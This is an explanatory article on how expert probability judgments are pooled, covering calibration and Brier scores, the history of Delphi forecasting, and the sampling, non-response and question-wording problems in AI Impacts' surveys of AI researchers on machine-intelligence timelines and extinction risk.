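# Pooling expert probabilities when there is no formal model: methods, biases, and surveys of AI researchers

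## What it means to pool expert probabilities

Pooling expert probabilities means asking several experts how likely an event is and combining their answers into one probability. Governments, companies and researchers do this when they must plan for an event whose probability nobody can calculate, such as a major war, a severe accident at a nuclear plant, or the arrival of machines that can do all human work. The combined figure is a summary of opinions, but readers easily mistake it for a measurement because it looks like any other probability. Its worth depends on who gave the opinions, what exactly the organisers asked, and how they combined the answers.

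### Probability as a degree of belief

A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that states how strongly a person believes an event will happen. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014), a review of the mathematics, gives two rules that it must follow, like any other probability. Whatever is certain gets probability 1, and if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. A researcher who puts 0.2 on machines matching human workers by the end of 2035, and 0.3 on their first doing so between 2036 and 2050, must therefore put 0.5 on their doing so by the end of 2050. The rules can reveal contradictions within one person's beliefs, but they do not settle who is right when one expert gives an event 0.3 and another gives it 0.7, since both can be following the rules.

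We can base the probabilities of many events on something better than belief. The chance of rolling two sixes (1 in 36) follows from how dice fall, and a life insurer can count how many of last year's sixty-year-olds died. "No formal model" means there is no agreed mechanism to calculate from and no series of similar cases to count. According to *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019), statistical models typically outperform human intuition where data are plentiful and structured, but where data are sparse, fast-changing or missing, people can still draw on loosely similar experience that a statistical model cannot take as input.

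Pooled judgment is a fallback, as its early advocates acknowledged. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) argued that planners rely on intuition about the distant future whether they admit it or not. Until a satisfactory predictive theory exists, they thought it better to collect that intuition systematically from experts than to guess casually.

Several people have built formal models of when AI will reach or pass human ability, so "no formal model" does not mean that none exists. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares their results, drawing on a 2023 review by Wynroe and colleagues. The median year, by which the probability reaches 50%, was 2052 in the "biological anchors" model, which uses the brain to estimate how much computing power training such a system would need. It was 2064 in a model of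 whole brain emulation, the copying of a human brain in software. It was after 2100 in two other models, and after 3000 in one that extrapolates from the pace of past conceptual insights.

In the same comparison, the forecasts based on judgment were closer together. The median on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, gave 2043. The AI risk analysts Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky gave 2040 and 2060 respectively. Grace and her co-authors, who work with the research group AI Impacts, surveyed authors at leading AI venues. Their surveys gave 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

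Part of the spread arises because, as Grace and colleagues point out, some of these forecasts concern artificial general intelligence and others "transformative" AI, which might change the economy without being general. But models can differ by nearly a thousand years, even if the arithmetic in each is correct, because they assume different mechanisms of progress. No experiment has yet settled whether computing power, brain scanning or the supply of insights is what matters, so someone has to judge which model to believe and what numbers to put into it. Cotra, for example, built the biological-anchors model, but her personal median in 2022 was twelve years earlier than the date the model had produced. Such models still depend on subjective probability, but it enters through the assumptions, where critics can inspect it.

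The closer agreement among the judgmental forecasts is weak evidence that they are right, because the forecasters read much the same news and often read one another's work.

### Odds, averages and scores

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 0.8 gives odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4, or four to one, and a probability of 0.5 gives odds of 1. To turn odds back into a probability, divide the odds by one plus the odds, so odds of 4 give 4/5 = 0.8. Differences between probabilities near 0 or 1 are easier to see as odds. If one expert says 0.01 and another says 0.001, their probabilities are less than one percentage point apart, but their odds, 1 to 99 and 1 to 999, differ about tenfold. If the event is a disaster, the expected loss also differs about tenfold.

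Dietrich and List illustrate averaging with three climate experts who give an event probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The mean (the sum divided by three) and the median (the middle answer) are both 0.5. An organiser who trusts one expert more can weight the mean, and with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 respectively it falls to 0.42. The mean and median differ when answers are lopsided. If the highest answer rises from 0.7 to 1, the mean rises to 0.6 but the median stays at 0.5. The same effect appeared in a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, which asked how likely it was that the long-run result of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. Either the median of 5% or the mean of 9% could be reported as what AI researchers think, and the mean was higher because a minority gave high answers.

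We can tell whether a forecaster's probabilities deserve trust only by comparing them with outcomes. A forecaster is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the events she gives a 70% chance happen. But a well-calibrated forecaster can still be uninformative. In a town where it rains on 50 days out of 100, one forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every morning. Another says 90% on 50 mornings, and it rains on 45 of them; she says 10% on the other 50, and it rains on 5. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second forecaster's predictions help people decide whether to carry an umbrella.

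The Brier score separates the two. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, averaged over all questions, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 0.9 forecast of rain gives a squared difference of 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it stays dry. The forecaster who always says 0.5 has a squared difference of 0.25 every day, so her score is 0.25. Her rival has a squared difference of 0.01 on 90 days and 0.81 on ten, which averages 0.09.

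Both measures need many questions with known answers. A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance and sees it happen scores poorly on that question, but events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 10% happen one time in ten. The forecasts that people most want to pool are about events that can happen only once, perhaps decades from now. Such a forecast can be checked against only one outcome, and only after the decision it was meant to inform.

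### From choosing experts to checking forecasts

McAndrew and colleagues divide the difficulties of combining forecasts into collecting the data, choosing how to combine it, and evaluating the result. In practice there are more steps. Organisers decide who counts as an expert, invite some of them, and hope that those who reply resemble those who do not. They define the event precisely enough that different readers will understand it the same way, and choose whether to ask for the probability that it happens by a given year or the year by which it reaches a given probability. They may let the experts see one another's reasons and revise their answers. Then they choose a formula to combine the answers into one, perhaps weighting experts by competence. Finally, they compare the result with what happened, if that is possible.

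A choice at any of these points can change the final number. According to McAndrew and colleagues, there is no normative theory for combining several expert opinions into one distribution, so researchers mostly compare methods by how accurate their forecasts are. Where no outcomes exist yet, an organiser has to rely on evidence from other subjects, which may not carry over.

### Early history

The idea that a crowd's average can be more accurate than its members goes back at least to Francis Galton, who reported in 1907 on a crowd's estimates of a single quantity. For a study produced in November 1951, the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force, used a questionnaire to ask seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to do the United States irreparable damage. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, one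 expert settled on 167 and another on more than twice as many. In 1961 the statistician Mervyn Stone named the weighted average of probability distributions the "opinion pool".

In RAND's Delphi procedure, experts answer questionnaires over several rounds without knowing who gave which answers, and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, wrote that its purpose was to obtain "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts".

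Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study used the Delphi method to make long-range forecasts. Of the roughly 150 people they approached, 82 answered at least one questionnaire, and 42 of those were RAND staff or consultants. There were six panels, one each on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war and weapons. Members of the breakthroughs panel received a list of 49 possible advances and spread their probabilities for each over a series of future periods. From each person's answers, Gordon and Helmer calculated the year by which the advance had an even chance of having happened, then reported the median and quartiles of those years. For reliable weather forecasts, the median was 1975 and the quartiles were 1972 and 1988. AI researchers now answer survey questions of much the same form.

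*How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman 2020), a short retrospective for RAND, lists artificial organs, oral contraceptives and automatic translation among the panels' successes. The failures include one panelist's idea of a weapon that would control gravity, and the forecast that the world's population would reach eight billion in 2100; the population was already 7.8 billion when Bauman wrote. Her list mixes group forecasts with the ideas of single panelists and attaches no probabilities, so nobody could compute a Brier score from it. Even a forecast with a probability can be hard to judge. The median panelist in 1964 gave another major war a 10% chance within ten years and a 25% chance within twenty-five. If that meant a third world war, none came, but that outcome is compatible with a 25% forecast.

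Gordon and Helmer did not claim that their predictions were reliable, only that explicit, reasoned opinions would make planners less likely to be surprised. Ten years later, in RAND's own *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) went further and called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, useful at most as an informal exercise.

Nuclear engineers, by contrast, already had a model when they turned to expert judgment. In the early 1970s, commercial reactors had not run long enough for anyone to estimate from experience how often meltdowns happen. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, broke a severe accident into chains of smaller failures, such as a valve that sticks or a pump that does not start, and combined their probabilities. Records existed for many of the parts, and judgment had to fill the gaps. For a later study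 of five American plants, completed in 1990, the Commission convened panels of specialists and collected their probabilities by a formal procedure. This setting is more favourable than a forecast of AI because the experts supply pieces of a calculation whose structure engineers broadly accept, and some of those pieces can later be tested.

The first known poll on human-level AI dates from 1972. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field. Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, wrote that an "objective basis is lacking at present", so one could only record samples of opinion. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* reads his chart as a roughly even split between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years until a computer shows intelligence at adult human level.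 On the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs, about half of those who replied chose "negligible", most of the rest chose "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". The article gives few other details of the method, and AI Impacts could not establish whether Michie ran the poll himself.

AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* remarks that these answers do not fit the common picture of early AI researchers as wild optimists. The respondents who said 20 years were wrong, since no machine had adult human intelligence by 1992. Those who said 50 years predicted 2022, and people still argue over whether any machine has adult human intelligence, because the survey gave no test for it.

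### Two uses of a poll

Michie's poll can be read as a record of what computer scientists believed in 1972, or as an estimate of when human-level machines would arrive. A survey can be good for one purpose and bad for the other.

Dietrich and List draw a matching distinction in the theory of pooling. A collective opinion may have a procedural justification, in that it represents the group's members fairly, or an epistemic one, in that it reflects the evidence and tracks the truth. These aims conflict when some members know more than others, because fair representation may require equal weights, while accuracy requires giving more weight to the more competent, even if most of the group then has little influence. An organiser who wants to describe a profession's opinion should draw a random sample, follow up with people who do not reply and leave the answers unadjusted. One who wants to forecast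 may give most respondents zero weight or push the average toward an extreme, but either step would misrepresent what the profession thinks.

If a profession of 10,000 people gives an event an average probability of 0.2, a survey that reaches all of them and reports 0.2 measures their average belief exactly. But if events to which the profession gives 0.2 happen six times in ten, 0.2 is a bad forecast, and better sampling won't fix it because the error is in the beliefs themselves. Five outsiders with a strong record might forecast the event far better, but their forecasts wouldn't show what the profession thinks.

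Larger samples only help describe what respondents believe. Grace and colleagues had 738 participants in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, and the confidence interval around their pooled forecast narrowed. They explain that the narrower interval reflects greater certainty about the average respondent's view, and that the respondents' predictions had not converged. The narrower interval also does not mean that the date being forecast is well known.

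*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* both describes what AI researchers believe and uses their answers to estimate what will happen. Its claim that concern about existential risk extends well beyond a small number of experts is about the profession, and a survey is the right way to test it. Its date of 2047 for an even chance of HLMI is an estimate about the future, which the paper presents more cautiously. It notes that the respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that their answers differ so widely that only a limited number can be near the truth. It still describes AI researchers as among the people best placed to make an educated guess, because they know the technology and have watched it advance.

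Pooled probabilities can accurately summarize what experts answered without being good estimates of what will happen. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the pooled probability reached 50% in 2047 for machines able to do every task, and in 2116 for machines able to do every occupation. Both dates can be correct as summaries of the answers to two questions. But if machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, the dates cannot both be good estimates of when machines will have those abilities.

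## Who is asked and who answers

An organiser who wants expert probabilities has to decide who the experts are and then get them to reply. If the list leaves out people whose opinions matter, the results can be misleading even if everyone listed replies. Even with a good list, the results can be misleading if the people who reply hold different opinions from those who don't, which survey researchers call non-response bias.

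### Drawing up the list

AI Impacts selects experts by where they have published. For the 2023 survey, it wrote to every author it could find an address for who had recently published at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the journal JMLR. Most of these venues are conferences because most machine learning research appears at them. The 2016 and 2022 surveys covered only NeurIPS and ICML. Critics can reconstruct the list and dispute the selection rule, because nobody has to judge who is expert enough. A doctoral student with one co-authored paper counts as much as a professor who has worked in the field for thirty years.

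Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey's list of venues omits FAccT and AIES, two conferences on the ethics of AI. Grace and colleagues found that authors from the four new venues held opinions similar to those of authors from the original two, so the choice among technical venues seems to matter little. The comparison did not cover FAccT or AIES, so it does not show how researchers who publish there would have answered.

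The list also misses people who have stopped publishing, and a higher response rate would not correct this. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the organisers of the December 2024 round think the list probably contains too few researchers from the frontier AI companies, which publish less and less at the six venues. These researchers work with systems that outsiders have not yet seen, so they may know more about near-term progress, though they also earn their living from it.

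In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts: people from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people from two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most cited authors in AI. Grace and colleagues list this survey among the forerunners of their own. Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied. The response rate was 10% in the Greek association and 65% among the AGI conference-goers, who presumably already took the idea of human-level machines seriously. The AGI conference-goers were a fifth of the people invited but supplied 72 of the 170 answers, or 42%. Readers can allow for this by looking at each group separately, but it is hard to say whose opinion the combined figure represents.

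The Forecasting Research Institute instead built a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began work in 2025. The institute invites computer scientists, employees of AI companies, economists and policy researchers. It puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments. An invited panel can include company staff who don't appear on a list of authors. Because largely the same people answer each time, a shift in the median mostly reflects people changing their minds. AI Impacts draws up a fresh list for every round, so part of any shift in its results could come from a change in who replied. But LEAP depends on the organisers' judgment of who belongs in it, and people willing to fill in questionnaires repeatedly may not be typical of their professions.

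Looser methods are common in the press. Palisade Research, a non-profit, interviewed current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic about the risk of extinction. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found them through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety teams were overrepresented. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI, including preprints. Of these, 23 (22.3%) said that AGI already exists. Such reports can show that some researchers hold a view, but they are poor evidence of how many do.

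### Does building AI qualify someone to forecast it?

People who train models know which problems have remained unsolved despite years of effort and which were solved quickly. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that these researchers may know less about the non-technical factors that influence AI. How much this matters depends on the question. For the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), respondents are told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, which keeps it fairly close to what a researcher knows. The chance that advanced AI ends in catastrophe also depends on how companies and governments behave, which researchers learn little about from working in a field like computer vision.

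Few respondents have studied the long-run questions in depth. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, reports in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), considered this lack of thought a much larger complication than any bias in who replied. He read the answers on risk as intuitive reactions from people who had not thought about the subject very seriously.

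Some invitees agreed and were more critical. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he doubted most respondents were analysing the risks carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it, because the questionnaire invited speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism. Grace concedes much of this. She calls the forecasts rough estimates, and would often rather they prompt dedicated analysis than have anyone act on the exact numbers. Much as Gordon and Helmer did in 1964, she argues that policymakers rely on guesses anyway, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better.

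For LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public in spring 2026 when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 2030 for the experts, 2028 for the superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The three groups' medians for the longest task a model would manage at that success rate by the end of 2026 were 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The experts were closer to the superforecasters than to the public on both questions. This suggests that people can reach similar forecasts by following the subject closely, without a career in it, though it does not show that either group is right.

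### How AI Impacts runs its surveys

The invitation is deliberately vague. In 2023 it gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts announced the survey in advance, paid respondents $50 and sent many reminders. In 2022, trial mailings brought response rates of 8–9%, compared with about 17% after several reminders. Paying more does not seem to help. When a commenter suggested offering $100 to a smaller sample, Grace replied that she had already tried $100 and that, if anything, it had lowered the response. The organisers also tested the wording by having people take the survey while explaining aloud what they thought each question meant.

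No respondent sees every question. The organisers show most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, which lets the survey cover more topics while taking each person about 15 minutes. In 2023 the HLMI question received 1,714 answers, the question about full automation of labor received 774, and each of 39 narrower tasks received around 250. The smaller counts arise mainly because fewer people were shown those questions. On average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. Random assignment makes the people who answer different questions comparable, but it doesn't correct any bias from who chose to take part in the survey.

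The response rate has fallen over the four rounds. The first round is the subject of *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

| Round | Venues | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | about 17% |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% |
| December 2024 | 6 | 2,052 (1,580 after exclusions) | 10% |

In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers. It ran another survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. On its website, AI Impacts describes the 2024 round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its 2023 round was much larger. According to Portfolio, the organisers of the 2024 round sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses, and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake.

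The 472 people removed were 23% of those who replied. If the same share of the whole mailing list was ineligible, the response rate among eligible researchers was still about 10%. If every ineligible person on the list replied, it was about 8%.

AI Impacts defends its 15% response rate by comparing it with those of other surveys. Hamilton (2003) analyzed 199 surveys and found a median response rate of 26%, but an expected rate of only about 10% for lists of more than 20,000 people. A survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) had 53% more respondents than the 2023 AI Impacts survey, but a response rate of 4%. Grace adds that the paper does not appear to report any attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias. She is comparing a rival survey with her own, but the gap in response rates is large. These comparisons show that AI Impacts did about as well as one could expect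 with busy professionals, but not that 15% is enough. A commenter under Grace's post pointed out that the medical journal JAMA asks for response rates above 60%.

### What the non-respondents could change

Suppose 10% of the people invited to a survey reply, and 51% of those hold a certain view. These figures fit the December 2024 round, in which 51% of respondents put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. The respondents who hold the view make up 0.10 × 0.51 = 5.1% of everyone invited. Without an assumption about the other 90%, the share of all invitees who hold the view could be anywhere from 5.1%, if no non-respondents hold it, to 5.1% + 90% = 95.1%, if all of them do.

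If a fraction *r* of the invitees reply and a fraction *s* of those hold the view, the share among all invitees lies between *rs* and *rs* + (1 − *r*). The width of this range, 1 − *r*, depends only on the response rate. Two thousand replies from 20,000 invitations give the same 90-point range as 200 replies from 2,000. A response rate of 15% gives a range of 85 points, and the 4% rate of O'Donovan and colleagues gives 96, despite their larger sample. The usual confidence interval doesn't include this uncertainty, because it is calculated as if the respondents were a random sample of the invitees.

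The lower limit can still be useful. Grace notes that people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. In the December 2024 round, about 760 researchers (51% of the 1,489 who answered) put that risk at 10% or more, which refutes the claim whatever the non-respondents think. A claim about what most AI researchers believe would also need evidence about the non-respondents.

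Working out from survey replies how many people hold a view requires an estimate of how strongly the view affects the decision to reply. Suppose people who hold the view are *k* times as likely to reply as people who do not. If the true share is *p*, the share among the replies will be *s* = *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*). Solving for the true share gives *p* = *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)). If *s* is 51% and both groups are equally likely to reply (*k* = 1), the true share is also 51%. It is 41% if people who hold the view are 1.5 times as likely to reply, 26% if they are three times as likely, and 61% if they are only two-thirds as likely.

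Christiano reasoned in this way about the 2023 survey, in which roughly 40% of respondents gave such outcomes a 10% chance or more. He argued that for the true share to be 20%, concerned researchers would have to be about three times as likely to reply as unconcerned ones. He found this implausible because the invitation mentioned only progress in AI. Response rates differed by a factor of at most about 1.5 between demographic groups, such as academia and industry or junior and senior authors, and he guessed that the factor for opinions was similar. That puts the true share between 30% and 50%. His guess relies on an analogy with demographics, however, because organisers can look up where non-respondents work but not what they think.

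### Evidence about who stayed away

Some people declined to take part because of their opinions. Dietterich told Scientific American that he declined after reading the questions, many of which he thought were written from the perspective of people who already feared an existential catastrophe. His objection had some basis, since the 2016 questionnaire included an excerpt from an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about the risks of highly advanced AI and asked whether it pointed to an important problem. Grace replies that in 2023 half of the respondents saw questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction.

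Grace cites a tiny informal poll that suggested around 10% of non-respondents were objectors like Dietterich, and she doubts that the figure is so high. She argues that even 10% would have only a small effect, and a rough calculation supports her. In 2023, 10% of the non-respondents would have been 8.5% of everyone invited. Half of the respondents put the risk at 5% or more. If all the objectors put it lower, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the share among everyone invited would be 0.915 × 50%, or about 46%. The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the other non-respondents resembled the respondents.

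Of the people who answered any questions, 95% reached the end. About 15% of those who looked at the questions answered none, but they could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Grace also works out a worst case, in which the people who dropped out or skipped the later extinction questions were the least worried. The true median would then be the current 45th percentile of the answers, which is still 5%. This nearly rules out a bias from people quitting in annoyance, but not one from people never opening the email.

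AI Impacts looked up the demographic details of many non-respondents. Women responded at about 66% of the overall rate and generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. But women were only about a tenth of the people invited, so they made up about 6.6% of respondents, 3.4 percentage points below their share of those invited. Even if women and men differed by 20 points on some question, correcting for this would change the overall result by less than one point.

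People with undergraduate degrees from Asia took part at 84% of the overall rate. Those who replied expected HLMI sooner and gave higher median risks than other respondents. Correcting for their underrepresentation would therefore shift the pooled answers toward earlier HLMI and higher risk, which is the opposite of what most critics suspect.

The organisers' reputation could also bias the survey, because people who fear AI might recognise the names and be more willing to take part. In 2022 Grace sent invitations under various logos and affiliations, including Oxford, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its concern about AI risk. She saw no systematic difference in response, though she says it was not a careful experiment.

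A stronger test uses only respondents who had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines "a little" or "very little". They are unlikely to have joined out of fear of AI, and their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%. People strongly worried about AI therefore cannot account for the median. But because people answer in round numbers, opinion can shift a good deal while the median stays at 5%. The people in this subgroup had also still chosen to take part. Mitchell, who ignored her own invitation because she does not usually do extra work for strangers, suspected that respondents tend to have emptier inboxes or want to make their voices heard, and that they are more junior as a result.

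Critics have also questioned the funding of AI Impacts, part of which has come from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as an existential threat. Grace replies that such work is easy to fund, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money raised for the survey was spent on paying respondents in order to reduce bias. Funders could influence the questions more easily than who replies, and anyone can read the questions.

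### Narrowing the range

The most direct remedy is to pursue a small random sample of the non-respondents much harder. Suppose that, in the example with a 10% response rate, the organisers pick several hundred silent invitees at random and keep contacting them, by telephone or through colleagues, until 60% have answered, and that 40% of those who answer hold the view. This group represents 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 21.6% of everyone invited, which raises the lower limit to 26.7%. Those who still refuse represent 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%, so if all of them held the view, the total would be 62.7%, which is the upper limit. Apart from sampling error, a few hundred interviews would narrow the range from 90 percentage points to 36, with no assumption about the people who never reply. Grace says her team could still try a version of this, paying some people much more than $50 and measuring the effect. The failure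 of the $100 offer suggests that money alone may not be enough.

An easier check is to compare early replies with those that came only after reminders. People who reply only to the fourth email would have been non-respondents if the organisers had stopped at three, so they may resemble the people who never reply. If late answers match early ones, a large bias is less likely. If late answers are consistently higher or lower, the average for everyone invited probably lies further in that direction than the survey's result.

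Christiano argued that non-response distorts comparisons less, such as which tasks researchers expect machines to master first or how opinion changes between rounds. If the same kinds of people don't respond each time, much of the error cancels out. For comparisons over time, this assumption became harder to make when the response rate fell from 15% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024. Some of the change in opinion between those rounds may reflect a change in who replied.

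## How the wording of a question changes the answer

AI Impacts often randomly assigns respondents to different wordings of a question, so if two large groups give very different answers, the wording must be the cause. The pooled date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but two ways of asking the same question within the 2023 survey gave dates 17 years apart.

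### Asking for a year or for a probability

In what AI Impacts calls the fixed-years form, respondents give the probability that machines will reach a milestone within 10, 20 and 50 years. In the fixed-probabilities form, they give the number of years until the probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. For HLMI, the longest period in the fixed-years form is 40 years instead of 50 because of a mistake in an earlier questionnaire. The organisers kept the 40-year period so that the rounds would stay comparable.

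A person with settled beliefs about when HLMI will arrive has one cumulative distribution, a curve showing the probability that it will have arrived by each year. Both forms of the question ask for points on that curve. If she thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, she should answer "50%" when asked how likely it is within 20 years, and "20 years" when asked how long it will take for the probability to reach 50%.

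In 2023, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned equal proportions of respondents to the fixed-probabilities and fixed-years forms, and kept each person on the same form throughout. The pooled probability of HLMI reached 50% after 17 years in the 875 fixed-probabilities answers and after 34 years in the 837 fixed-years answers. Fixed-years questions had also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

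The difference exists before anyone pools the answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the median response to each question in the 2023 survey, for both HLMI and the full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which every occupation could be automated.

| Question | Median for HLMI | Median for FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
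| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

For HLMI, the median respondent gave a 50% chance at 20 years in one form of the question. In the other form, the median was 30% at 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years. The two forms agree better on when the chance of FAOL reaches 10%, which is at 40 years in one and 50 in the other. But half of the FAOL respondents answered questions only about dates up to 50 years away, and most of them gave 10% or less even at 50 years. For these people, any date for a 50% chance of FAOL comes from a curve that the analysts fitted to their answers.

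Adamczewski shows that the effect also appears in forecasts of when a familiar job, retail sales, will be automated. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of automation by 2043 in the fixed-years form, but about 85% of respondents to the fixed-probabilities form named 2043 or earlier as the year when the chance would reach 50%.

### Anchoring and other explanations

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just seen, even if they know it is irrelevant. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

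Professional training does not seem to prevent anchoring. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack had legal professionals roll a pair of loaded dice before proposing a sentence in a shoplifting case. The average sentence was about five months when the dice showed 3 and about eight months when they showed 9.

Another experiment in Tversky and Kahneman's article closely resembles the comparison in the AI surveys, except that the answers were known. One group gave values for 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, that they thought had a 10% or a 90% chance of exceeding the truth. A second group saw the first group's median values and gave the odds that each one exceeded the truth. If the form of the question made no difference, the second group would have given odds of nine to one, but their median was three to one. Tversky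 and Kahneman suggested that the second group had started from the value they were shown, or from even odds, and adjusted too little. The first group was overconfident, since outcomes to which they gave 10% happened 24% of the time. The second group was too cautious.

A tendency to answer close to 50% explains only part of the pattern for HLMI. It fits the answers for 40 years, where the fixed-years median was 50% and the other form implies something between 50% and 90%. But for 20 years, the fixed-years respondents gave 30%, further from even odds than the 50% in the other form. Their answers imply later arrival throughout, so something else must also be making their estimates later.

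Part of the reason may be that asking for the year in which the chance reaches 90% suggests that there is such a year. A respondent who doubts that HLMI will ever arrive has to write "never" in a space meant for a number, but in the fixed-years form she can simply give low probabilities.

Some respondents also misread the fixed-years questions. A cumulative probability cannot fall as the period gets longer, because anything that happens within 10 years also happens within 20. In 2023, 206 of the 2,752 people who answered timing questions gave falling probabilities at least once. Grace and colleagues discarded those answers. They also discarded the same people's answers to other questions if the probabilities added up to 100%, since these people had probably divided the total among separate periods.

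A respondent who made this mistake but gave rising numbers would have passed the check. Suppose she meant 10% for the first ten years, 30% for the next ten and 50% for the twenty after that. Her probability of HLMI within 40 years is 90%, but the analysts would record 50%. Nobody knows how many such answers remain in the data, but they would make the fixed-years forecasts look later than respondents intended.

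### Every task and every occupation

In the surveys, forecast dates differ most between two descriptions of machines that can replace human workers. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines working without human help can do every task better than human workers and at lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when people could build, for each occupation, machines that "carry out the task" better than humans do and for less money. Both questions ask respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to think about feasibility, not adoption.

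An occupation is either a complicated task or a collection of simpler ones, and the FAOL definition calls an occupation a "task". Machines that can do every task should therefore be able to do every occupation, so HLMI should come no earlier than FAOL. Grace and colleagues say more cautiously that HLMI seems either to imply that FAOL has already happened or to suggest that it is close. Yet respondents in every round placed HLMI decades before FAOL. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio.

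| Round | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Forecasts for single occupations show the same conflict. In 2023, the 50% dates for automating surgeons and AI researchers were both later than the date for HLMI, even though HLMI should include surgical tasks such as removing an appendix. Few respondents necessarily contradicted themselves, because they were again randomly assigned to different questions, but the average opinion of the profession, as the survey measured it, is inconsistent.

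The organisers do not know why respondents gave later dates for FAOL than for HLMI, and their design cannot isolate the cause because the two questions differ in several ways. For example, only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption", so people who expect a war or an economic collapse would give later dates for FAOL.

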